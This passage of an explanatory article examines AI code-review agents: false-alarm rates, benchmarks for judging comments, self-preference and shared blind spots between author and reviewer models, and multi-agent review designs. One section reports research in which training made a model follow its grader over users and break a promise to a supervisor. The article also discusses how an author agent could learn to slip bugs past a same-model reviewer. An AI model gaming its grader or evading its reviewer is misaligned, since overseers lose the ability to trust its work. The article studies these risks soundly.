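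Suppose a team has 1,000 pull requests, of which 100 contain a serious bug. An agent flags 60 of those 100 and 7% of the 900 sound ones, which is 63, so more than half of its warnings are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 had a serious bug, the agent would flag 12 of them and about 69 sound ones, and 85% of its warnings would be wrong. The agent's error rates are the same in both cases, so a team can't predict what share of the warnings will be wrong without knowing how often its own pull requests have serious bugs.

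### Can agents recognise a wrong comment?

One remedy is to have an agent check each finding before a developer sees it. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this on 1,199 review comments from popular Python projects. Each agent could search the repository and read the change before deciding whether a comment's technical claims were correct.

Three experts had judged 764 of the comments correct and only 65 incorrect. To get more incorrect ones, the researchers altered 370 correct comments. They reversed the meaning of 130, for example by changing "these imports are not used" to "these imports are used". They replaced the name of a function or another piece of code in 88, and moved 152 to the wrong place in the same pull request.

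The test set contained 229 valid comments and 130 invalid ones. The paper doesn't report kappa, but its other figures are enough to calculate it.

| Judge | Valid comments accepted | Invalid comments caught | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 63.8% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.4% | 9.2% | 65.5% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% | 11.5% | 67.1% | 0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.7% | 20.8% | 70.5% | 0.23 |
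| Sentinel | 98.7% | 37.7% | 76.6% | 0.42 |

The general models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 each approved 95% of the comments and were only slightly more accurate than a judge that approves every comment.

The researchers trained Sentinel for this task, starting from a small model that caught just 2.3% of the invalid comments. During training, a stronger model with access to the right answers suggested what evidence to look for next. In one case, the small model was checking a comment about an unused import. It searched the version of the project from before the pull request, didn't find the import and was about to reject the comment. But the pull request itself added the import, so the stronger model suggested reading the change first.

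Still, the low scores may understate how well the models would do on real false alarms. Most of the invalid comments were artificial, and some of the alterations resemble slips that a helpful reader would silently correct. If a comment is misplaced, an agent might find the code it really refers to and accept the comment. Pan and colleagues noticed some of this behaviour and gave credit when a model explicitly identified and corrected the mistake. Sentinel was trained on the same kinds of alteration, so its lead could shrink on mistakes that reviewing agents actually make. Newer general models may also do better.

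Even a weak filter does some good if it rarely rejects valid findings. Suppose an agent makes 100 findings, of which 30 are wrong. A filter with GLM-5.3's rates would remove about six of the wrong findings and one valid one, raising precision from 70% to about 74%. A filter with Sentinel's rates would raise it to about 79%. Developers would still have to check most of the wrong findings themselves.

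Augmented precision on ReviewBench also depends on an AI judge, which decides whether unlisted findings are valid. If that judge accepted comments as readily as these models, it would count many false alarms as real problems and make every agent look more precise. Pan and colleagues didn't test GitHub's judge, which may be stricter.

### When is a comment worth making?

A finding can be correct and still waste a developer's time. For OpenAI's Codex reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

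value = P(correct) × cost saved − checking cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is 1 − P(correct). The cost saved is what the team avoids by learning about the problem now, such as hours spent tracing a crash after release. The team saves this only if the finding is right.

The checking term doesn't include a probability because a developer has to read and verify every comment, right or wrong. The false-alarm term covers the additional harm a wrong comment might cause, such as an unnecessary edit or making developers less willing to read the next comment.

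For the web shop, suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. If a warning about the blank-address crash has a 70% chance of being right and would save 120 minutes if it is, it saves an average of 0.7 × 120 − 5 − 0.3 × 15 = 74.5 minutes.

| Comment | Minutes saved if right | Chance of being right | Value in minutes | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
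| The export crashes on a blank address | 120 | 70% | +74.5 | 15% |
| A variable has a confusing name | 10 | 70% | −2.5 | 80% |
| A code comment has a typo | 3 | 100% | −2 | Never worthwhile |

The last column comes from setting the value to zero and solving for the probability:

break-even chance = (checking cost + false-alarm cost) / (cost saved + false-alarm cost)

An agent should therefore report a possible crash even if the report is probably wrong, but comment on a variable name only if it's fairly sure. A single precision target for all comments could make an agent suppress uncertain warnings about serious bugs while posting many accurate remarks about typos.

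OpenAI nevertheless chose to put precision ahead of recall, accepting that its reviewer would miss somewhat more defects. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, which then catches no defects. The harm from a false alarm in the formula isn't fixed, because the tenth wrong comment in a week does more damage than the first. Developers can give the reviewer written instructions to report only the most certain and critical problems, to share as many findings as possible, or to do something in between.

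When a reviewer checks a model's code during training, a false alarm doesn't interrupt anybody, so OpenAI prefers those checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they are over-sensitive. A reviewer tuned for training could therefore be a poor choice for pull requests, and a high recall score alone isn't enough to decide which agent a team should use.

The formula also depends on an accurate estimate of P(correct), which the models in *CRJudgeBench* had trouble judging. If an agent believes that a comment that would save 15 minutes if right has a 90% chance of being right, posting it seems to save a net 7 minutes. If the true chance is 60%, the team loses 2 minutes on average.

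Running the code makes an agent's comments more likely to be right and quicker to check. If the agent attaches the command it ran and the resulting crash, the chance of being right might rise to 95% and the checking time might fall to one minute. The same comment would then be worth 12.5 minutes.

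## Is an agent a fair judge of work by a similar model?

Most precision and recall figures don't account for who wrote the code, yet the same product often writes and reviews it. Among the AI-reviewed pull requests that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified, Copilot reviewed about 96% of those it had written, OpenAI's Codex about 54% of its own, and Claude Code under 1%.

A fair reviewer would find the same share of defects in its own model's code as in equally difficult code from other sources, and raise false alarms at the same rate. The main argument for trusting an agent to do this is that checking a change can take less work than writing one. But the agent may favour code its own model wrote, or make the same mistakes as the author. Training may also have taught the author agent to write code that pleases graders, whether or not it is good.

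### Is checking easier than writing?

A correct change has to work in every case, so a reviewer can refute an incorrect one with a single failure. In the web shop, the author agent has to write an export that handles every order, while the reviewer only has to find one order that crashes it.

This advantage depends on knowing which cases to test. Suppose one order in 200 has a blank address. A random sample of 200 orders would contain no blank addresses about 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰), so a reviewer that tested the whole sample could easily miss the bug. A reviewer that tries a blank address needs only one test. Approving a change is also harder than rejecting it, because no number of successful exports proves that the next one will work.

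*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible, some of them wrong. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a reproduction, such as an input and the output it produced. The reviewer was right to reject the patch in 205 cases. In the other 27, the reviewer had usually still found a real defect, most often one that the official fix also had.

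The approvals were less reliable. Haiku, at a high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews described the defect that made the patch wrong. A reviewer therefore has to recognise that a defect matters as well as find it.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, got a much less encouraging result. They collected wrong implementations that ten coding agents had submitted as finished, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same agent. The ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing who had written them. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

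These reviews were probably harder than usual because the author agents normally submitted their work only after their own tests passed, so they had already removed many of the bugs that simple tests can find. An implementation counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a language model had written the task descriptions, so some of the code marked wrong may reflect an ambiguous request. Still, the result suggests that checking code is not much easier than writing it unless the reviewer tries something the author didn't.

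### OpenAI's reviewer study

OpenAI's Codex uses the same underlying model to write code changes and to review them. Trębacz and colleagues argue that reviewing takes less computation, because writing a correct change often requires a broad search and many tokens, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted checks.

GPT-5 reviewed code better when it could access the repository and run code, and training a model specifically for review improved the results further. The researchers judged this by having people rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects.

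They then varied how much computing the reviewer could use. At each budget, they counted how many known problems in OpenAI's own code GPT-5.1-Codex found again. An earlier reviewer had found these problems and people had confirmed them. GPT-5.1-Codex found a large share of the serious ones even when it used a small fraction of the tokens that the author agent had used. Extra budget mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. However, the reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the problems in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and that share fell faster as the budget shrank.

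In everyday use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI takes this to mean that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's work, and that using one model for both jobs hasn't meaningfully weakened oversight.

The data fit that reading but don't establish it. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's code. It could also mean that people are quicker to ignore comments on code they didn't write, or to abandon the pull request. OpenAI doesn't give the share of human-written pull requests that received a comment, so we can't tell from the 36% whether the reviewer is more lenient with Codex's code.

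The budget test has a more serious gap because its list of problems came from an earlier OpenAI reviewer. A bug that Codex tends to write and OpenAI's reviewers tend to miss would probably not be on the list, so the true recall on Codex-written code could be lower than the test suggests. OpenAI also didn't report how a different company's model did on the same code, so it's unclear whether Codex's code is harder for every reviewer or only for one built on the same model.

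### Preference for a model's own output

Research on self-preference grew quickly after *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng. They found that a model's preference for its own summaries of news articles was related to how well it could recognise them.

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so a preference alone doesn't show bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with independent "gold" judgments of their quality. For code, tests can replace the gold judgments. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures bias as the share of programs the judge approves minus the share that pass their tests. If a judge approves 80 of its own 100 programs and only 60 pass, its bias is 0.20. But the judge might overrate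 other models' code just as much, so this figure needs to be compared with its bias towards their code.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build that comparison into a ratio:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

The judges answered yes-or-no questions based on 5,685 tests from 177 programming problems. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, OpenAI's smaller GPT-oss-120B had 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.8. One Qwen model had 0.83, which is not clearly different from 1.

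GPT-5 was nevertheless the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge can have a high ratio and still make few mistakes overall. For example, one that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have a ratio of 20. The difficulty of the problems doesn't fully explain GPT-5's high ratio. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how hard they were to judge, its ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

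The ratio could also be high without favouritism. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes a program, it may misread the problem again when it judges that program, and so approve its own mistake.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a way to separate the two. They looked at questions that the judge's own model had answered worse than a competitor, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer anyway. They then replaced that answer with a third model's inferior answer to the same question:

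self-preference = P(vote for its own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

The question is equally hard for the judge whether the wrong answer is its own or another model's, so only the difference between the two cases counts as self-preference. On short Python problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong programs a 25.8% chance of winning and other models' wrong programs about 15.5%, a difference of 10.3 points. That was the largest effect among the 11 models tested on those problems, and for several of the others it was close to zero. Across all nine datasets, the comparison removed about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

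These models are old, and the programs are much shorter than most pull requests. The judges also compared answers directly, and Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference in that format than in yes-or-no grading. Still, the result is good evidence that researchers have often mistaken a judge's confusion for favouritism.

Being told who wrote something can itself bias a judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no right answers and found that judges showed no self-preference when they didn't know whose choices they were scoring. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, even when the label was false.

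A pull request often carries similar information, such as the name of the account that opened it or a line crediting an agent as co-author. Removing these details before the review takes little effort, but a model could still recognise its own coding style. It also doesn't correct misunderstandings that the author and the reviewer share.

### Mistakes that models share

Researchers measure whether two models' mistakes coincide by applying the kappa formula to whether each answer is right or wrong, and call the result error consistency. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If this happens on 94% of questions, their error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure so that when both models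 are wrong, they count as similar only if they favour the same wrong answer.

They then had nine judges, working without an answer key, mark other models' answers to difficult questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, Llama scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

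A reviewer model from another company may not be independent of the model that wrote the code. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues (2025) that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time.

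This evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice tests and shows only a correlation. A model reviewing code can correct itself in more ways, because it can run the program. Even so, *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspection, accepts that a model family may miss the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write.

Models do make the same mistakes in code review. One task in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) contained a faulty condition in Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. Every model approved it because they all relied on a misleading code comment and pull request description, which stated what the condition was supposed to do. Testing the condition would probably have exposed the fault, but running code made up only 8% of the agents' steps across the benchmark.

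*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight models from five developers on 265 changes that introduced a vulnerability. At least one agent found the flaw in 242 of them, and every agent missed it in the other 23. Some of those 23 flaws may be so hard to find that a human reviewer might miss them too. The misses are evidence of a shared blind spot only if a reviewer of similar skill but different training would have caught the flaws.

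Starting a fresh session with the same model doesn't provide that independence. Cuadron and Gupta gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. When an agent got a request wrong, restarting it on the same code didn't help. Telling it only that verification had failed, and allowing one repair attempt, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The failure message came from tests that the agent hadn't written.

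### Training an author to please its grader

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can teach a model to write good code or to write whatever the grader rewards, and the two look identical until the grader rewards something users don't want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such conflicts artificially. They trained copies of a model on invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who preferred ordinary loops. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. Neither style is more correct, so the researchers could measure whose side the model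 took:

gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users. The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't just become more responsive to preferences in general.

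The effect was larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then complete a coding task that was difficult without it. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

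The trend was weaker and less certain on two sets of tasks. In one of them, the model solved programming exercises as an agent, which is closer to work on a pull request than most of the other tasks. The versions tested also weren't finished products. The study shows that training can make a model more responsive to its grader, but it doesn't show that current author agents deceive their reviewers.

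In code review, the danger is that an author agent learns what persuades a reviewer. If graders give higher scores to confident comments, training could encourage such comments even on code that doesn't work. A reviewer built on a similar model might then accept those comments for the same reason the graders did.

OpenAI keeps its training grader separate from the reviewer it ships, partly because the grader can use extra information about the task, while the reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that an author agent trained too hard to satisfy one grader could learn overly cautious or stylised habits that frustrate users. A separate reviewer at least has different instructions and training.

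But the separation is incomplete because Codex's author and reviewer still share an underlying model. OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks. It acknowledges that it has no clean way to measure this, so it compares how often the reviewer finds useful problems in Codex-written and human-written pull requests. That comparison could miss this behavior, because if Codex learned to write bugs that the reviewer doesn't notice, the reviewer would make fewer comments and Codex's code would seem to have improved.

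### Same-product reviews on GitHub

An agent that is lenient towards its own product's work might leave fewer comments on it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared comment counts for the four products that had reviewed enough of both their own pull requests and others'.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request, other products' work | Comments per pull request, own product's work | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
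| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 | 0.14 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 | 0.27 |

Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left 58% to 65% more comments on average on their own product's pull requests, while Codex showed almost no difference. But the effect sizes, which measure how often a randomly chosen pull request from one group has more comments than one from the other, are small or negligible. With no ties, an effect size of 0.15 would mean that the own-product pull request had more comments in 57.5% of pairs. Most of the difference in the averages comes from a minority of pull requests with very many comments.

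The comparison doesn't show that agents are stricter with their own product. The pull requests in the two groups may differ in size, programming language and type of project. Even CodeRabbit, an outside reviewer, labelled 35% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions to restructure working code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. Extra comments could also be false alarms. Comparing products also isn't the same as comparing models, since one product may run several models and two products may run the same one.

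Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose two experiments that would answer the question more directly. To test for favouritism, researchers would give reviewers equivalent pull requests from known models, hide which model wrote each one, and change names and formatting without changing what the code does. To test for shared mistakes, they would insert known bugs and security flaws into realistic pull requests and have them reviewed by the model that wrote the pull request, a related model and an independent one. They would compare how many defects each reviewer found, how many false alarms it raised, and how well it located the problems, rated their severity and repaired them.

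At least two author models and two reviewers would be needed, because one model's code may be harder for everyone. With models A and B, the recall lost by reviewing one's own model is:

own-model loss = ½ × [(A on B's code + B on A's code) − (A on A's code + B on B's code)]

Suppose A finds 50% of the defects in its own code and 60% in B's. A may be worse at finding its own mistakes, or its code may be harder to review. If B finds 55% in A's code and 65% in its own, the loss is ½ × [(60 + 55) − (50 + 65)] = 0, and A's code is harder to review. If B instead finds 65% in A's code and 55% in its own, the loss is ½ × [(60 + 65) − (50 + 55)] = 10 percentage points.

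Nobody appears to have published the full experiment yet. Song's study comes closest. It used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of them code, with 150 errors planted in them. The same Claude model reviewed the work in a fresh session, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. With the same instructions, Claude had an F1 of 28.6% and GPT-5.4 had 32.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On the code alone, Claude had 40.7% and GPT-5.4 had 29.8%, but ten short programs are too few to be conclusive.

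The two models found partly different errors. In one run, at least one model found 85 of the 150 errors and both found 35, an overlap of 41%. Separate Claude sessions overlapped by 52% on average. Song's measurements are rough. The program that matched findings to errors could give credit just for naming the right line. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, although many of Claude's reviews were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score. Because the study had only one author model, it can't provide the four figures the formula requires.

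Planted errors would also be a problem in the larger experiment because they may not represent a model's blind spots, the mistakes it makes without noticing. Song's records indicate that Claude planted the errors itself, so it could make them on purpose and perhaps recognise them easily. Cuadron and Gupta's wrong implementations are closer to blind spots, because each was a real failure that an agent had submitted as finished, and the ten reviewers judged their own code as well as one another's. No reviewer was reliable overall, so having a different one of the ten models review the code would not have been enough to make those reviews trustworthy.

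## Do several reviewing agents do better than one?

Replacing one unreliable reviewer with another gains little, but a team can run several and combine their findings. The simplest way is to have one model review the same pull request several times in separate sessions, then count how many runs report each problem. A team can also mix models from different developers, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. Or it can use specialists, with one agent looking for security flaws, another checking the tests and so on. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, settled on up to seven specialists and a coordinator, according to Strategize Your Career's *AI Wrote More Code. Who Reviews It?*. In each case, a final agent can check the findings, merge duplicates and write one review.

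Extra reviewers cost money and can add false alarms, so a group is worth using only if it outperforms the best single reviewer available on the same budget.

### What a second reviewer adds

GitHub sets out the case for several reviewers in *More agents, fewer blind spots*, a post of 30 November 2026 that Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* reproduces. Suppose a reviewer has a 60% chance of flagging a particular bug. If n such reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one flags it is:

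chance of finding the bug = 1 − (1 − 0.6)ⁿ

Two reviewers would find the bug 84% of the time and three would find it 94% of the time.

This assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated, but models often err on the same cases. If each of two reviewers misses a bug with probability m, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

When r is 0, one reviewer's miss tells you nothing about the other's. When r is 1, they always miss the same bugs. For m = 0.4:

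| Correlation (r) | Both miss | At least one finds the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% |

If two reviewers each miss a bug with probability m, and their misses have correlation r, the second reviewer raises the chance of finding the bug by m × (1 − m) × (1 − r). A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the second reviewer's contribution compared with independent reviewers.

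Separate sessions don't guarantee a low correlation, because some bugs are harder to find than others. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of finding each bug in one half of a set and a 30% chance of finding each bug in the other half. One run still finds 60% of the bugs on average, but two runs would find only 75% and three would find 83%. Much of the extra effort goes into finding the easy bugs again. GitHub reports diminishing returns after the third run, and says some bugs stay hard for a given model however many times it runs.

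Adding a different model helps most if it tends to miss different bugs. Suppose the first model finds easy bugs 90% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, and the second model's rates on those same bugs are reversed. If their misses are independent, one run of each would find 93% of the bugs.

Real models are much less complementary than that. In Song's experiment with planted errors, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of 150 errors, including 35 that both models found. If their recall was equal, each found 60, and the correlation between their misses was about 0.3. Two Claude sessions with the same recall and the average overlap Song measured between sessions would have a correlation of about 0.5 and together find about 79 errors. These rough estimates suggest that using two different models finds slightly more errors than running the same model twice.

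### Voting on findings

More reviewers also raise more false alarms. The cheapest of GitHub's remedies is voting, which hides any finding that too few reviewers reported. In its example, three agents review a change to a product catalogue. All three notice that the code sets a cache's expiry time in the wrong units, and two notice that renaming a product leaves outdated information in the cache. Only one warns, wrongly, that a missing product would crash the app.

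| Votes needed | Wrong time units (real bug) | Out-of-date name (real bug) | Missing product (false alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| 2 | Shown | Shown | Hidden |
| 3 | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |

With a threshold of one vote, a third of the comments are wrong, and with a threshold of three, half of the real bugs go unreported. A threshold of two works perfectly here because the only finding with a single vote was wrong. If that finding had been right, a threshold of two would have hidden a real bug.

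Hard bugs are the most likely to go unreported this way. The table below shows how often a comment would reach the developer, assuming three independent reviewers.

| | One reviewer alone | 1 vote needed | 2 votes needed | 3 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier bug | 60% | 94% | 65% | 22% |
| Harder bug | 30% | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| False alarm | 20% | 49% | 10% | 1% |

Requiring two of three reviewers to flag a problem halves the false alarms compared with a single reviewer. It catches the easier bug slightly more often but the harder bug less often, because a majority vote among three improves detection only for bugs that each reviewer would find more than half the time. Voting also can't remove a false alarm that comes from a shared misunderstanding, since every reviewer will vote for it.

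### Checking findings instead of counting them

A final agent can keep a finding that only one reviewer made, if the agent can verify it. GitHub calls this agentic aggregation. In the catalogue example, the agent could check the rest of the code and drop the false warning. GitHub found that agentic aggregation produced better findings than voting, though it takes longer and costs more.

Anthropic's Claude Code team has several agents look for bugs in parallel, and a separate group of agents then votes on each finding, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*. Only findings with enough support become comments, and the system leaves out remarks purely about style. Anthropic also sells a version of this reviewer that lets customers choose a quick, standard or deep review, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code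 review* (2026).

With this design, only one agent has to find a bug, and the others just have to recognise it once it is pointed out. Suppose three agents search for the harder bug in the table, and the second group approves 90% of real findings and 20% of false ones. The developer would see the bug 59% of the time instead of 22%, and would still see the false alarm only about 10% of the time.

Those numbers depend on the second group recognising a wrong finding, which the general models in *CRJudgeBench* mostly failed to do. GPT-5.5 accepted about 91% of the invalid comments. If the second group were that lenient, the false alarm would get through 44% of the time.

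### GitHub's tests

GitHub used ReviewBench to compare groups of reviewing agents that ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or both. At $3 per pull request, the best mix found 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best setup with only one model, which could include repeated runs, found 61.3%. Mixing the models reduced missed critical bugs by about an eighth at no extra cost.

The true gain may be a little smaller. GitHub compared the best mix with the best one-model setup on the same benchmark, and there are more possible mixes, so the mixes had more chances of a lucky score.

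GitHub then refined its three review tiers in live experiments. The Lite and Balanced experiments involved 1.4 million pull requests between 16 September and 7 October, including some from outside the company. GitHub tested Max separately on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft.

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 × GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 × GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 × GPT-6.1 Sol, 2 × Claude Opus 5.5, 2 × GPT-6 Astra |
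| Method of combining findings | Voting | Check by GPT-6 Astra | Check by GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Precision | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Recall | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Findings per review | 1.24 | 1.14 | 2.01 |
| Share of critical findings that developers fixed | 60% | 70% | 76% |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
| Median time | 3.8 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 12.4 minutes |

The tiers use different models and ways of combining findings, so the results don't show what each extra reviewer contributes. Balanced has fewer reviewers than Lite but better precision and recall, probably because its model is stronger and another agent checks the findings.

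Recall here is also an estimate. GitHub compared Copilot's findings with problems that people or other agents had raised, so a bug that everyone missed doesn't lower any tier's score. A separate agent judged each finding's severity, and an agent also decided whether developers had fixed it.

Developers fixed slightly more critical problems per review with Lite than with Balanced (about 0.35 compared with 0.29). But Lite also posted about twice as many critical warnings that developers ignored or marked as wrong (0.23 compared with 0.12). A team that wants frequent checks during development might accept the extra warnings, especially since Lite costs a sixth as much.

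Max's value is harder to work out. Multiplying findings by precision gives about 1.5 real problems per review for Max and 0.9 for Balanced. Their reviews cost $9.27 and $1.50 on average, so each additional problem seems to cost about $13. However, dividing the real problems by recall implies that each pull request had about 2.2 problems to find in Max's test and 1.4 in Balanced's, so Max probably found more partly because there was more to find. On the same pull requests, Max's six extra points of recall would mean only about 0.1 more problems per review, at roughly $60 to $90 each. That is expensive for most bugs, though not for one that would stop a shop taking payments.

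A test of Lite that GitHub reported in October is the most direct evidence that a group can beat one reviewer in daily use. The test compared several independent runs with the single reviewer then in use. According to Help Net Security, recall rose by 13.6% and the share of comments that led to code changes rose by 8%, while the cost per review fell by 8%. These are relative changes, so a recall of 50% would have become about 57%. Since all the runs together cost less than the single reviewer, each run must have been much cheaper.

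A second model can also help before a pull request exists. GitHub's experimental Rubber Duck feature uses GPT-5.4 to critique the work of an author agent that runs on Claude, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026). The critique runs automatically after the agent drafts a plan, finishes a complex piece of code or writes tests. In one case, Rubber Duck found that three files still read a database entry that the new code had stopped writing.

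Adding Rubber Duck to Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus on SWE-Bench Pro. The gap must have been small, because Rubber Duck raised Sonnet's score by only 3.8% even on long tasks across several files, where it helped more than usual. GitHub compared Sonnet with and without Rubber Duck, so the result doesn't show whether a second Sonnet would have helped just as much.

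### Teams of specialists

Specialist agents have a weaker record. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared two teams of specialists with single agents on 328 Java code changes. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

Hydra Reviewer has 18 agents that each cover one topic, such as testing, security or naming. Each agent writes a comment, checks that it fits the topic and removes anything irrelevant. Another model then filters and summarises the comments. The single-agent version puts the instructions for all 18 topics in one prompt.

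Each agent in the other team could look up related code and had one specialised tool, such as a defect predictor or a formatting checker. The agents decided when to pass control to another agent. The single agent they were compared with had all the tools.

LLM judges graded the comments.

| | Hydra Reviewer | Single prompt | Tool-using team | Single tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity (1–10) | 7.97 | 8.68 | 8.22 | 8.61 |
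| Relevance (1–10) | 8.27 | 8.72 | 8.23 | 8.56 |
| Fully accurate | 48.6% | 55.8% | 74.9% | 63.6% |
| Partially accurate | 21.0% | 15.4% | 11.0% | 25.7% |
| Asked for a code change | 89.3% | 94.7% | 79.6% | 97.8% |
| Tokens per review | 47,222 | 1,610 | 35,031 | 3,667 |

The single prompt beat Hydra on every quality measure except the share of partially accurate comments, and used about 3% as many tokens. The tool-using team had one clear advantage over the single agent, with a share of fully accurate comments 11 percentage points higher. But a fifth of the team's comments didn't ask for any change to the code, which makes them less useful to developers.

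Li and colleagues also had another model revise the code in response to the reviews. Revisions based on Hydra's comments had significantly more problems than those based on the single prompt's comments in 15 of the 18 topics, including logic errors, which averaged 1.64 compared with 0.94. LLM judges also counted these problems, but the correlation between their counts and human counts ranged from only moderate to strong (0.40 to 0.68, depending on the topic).

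The study doesn't measure recall, because the judges scored the comments without a list of known bugs. A reviewer could score well by describing a minor problem clearly, even if it missed a crash. The results show that a team of specialists can cost far more without writing better comments. They don't contradict GitHub's finding that a group can catch more bugs, because the two studies measured different things.

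Splitting the work by topic also gives up much of the benefit in GitHub's formula. Three general reviewers have three chances to find a security flaw, while a team of specialists may have only one, from its security agent. Specialising helps only if the narrower focus makes that agent much better at finding such flaws. One Hydra review costs as much as running the single prompt 29 times.

Specialists make more sense when they have information that a general reviewer lacks. Strategize Your Career describes an AI reviewer that noticed missing fields in an implementation of JSON-RPC, a standard format for messages between programs. The engineer who writes it had reviewed the code but hadn't read enough of the standard to know the fields were required. This is only one anecdote, but a reviewer that has the standard can catch omissions that rereading the diff wouldn't reveal.

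### When nobody owns the whole

Dividing the work can also leave nobody checking whether the parts fit together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams of Claude agents that built software. Some of the teams reviewed one another's work as they built, but none reviewed pull requests.

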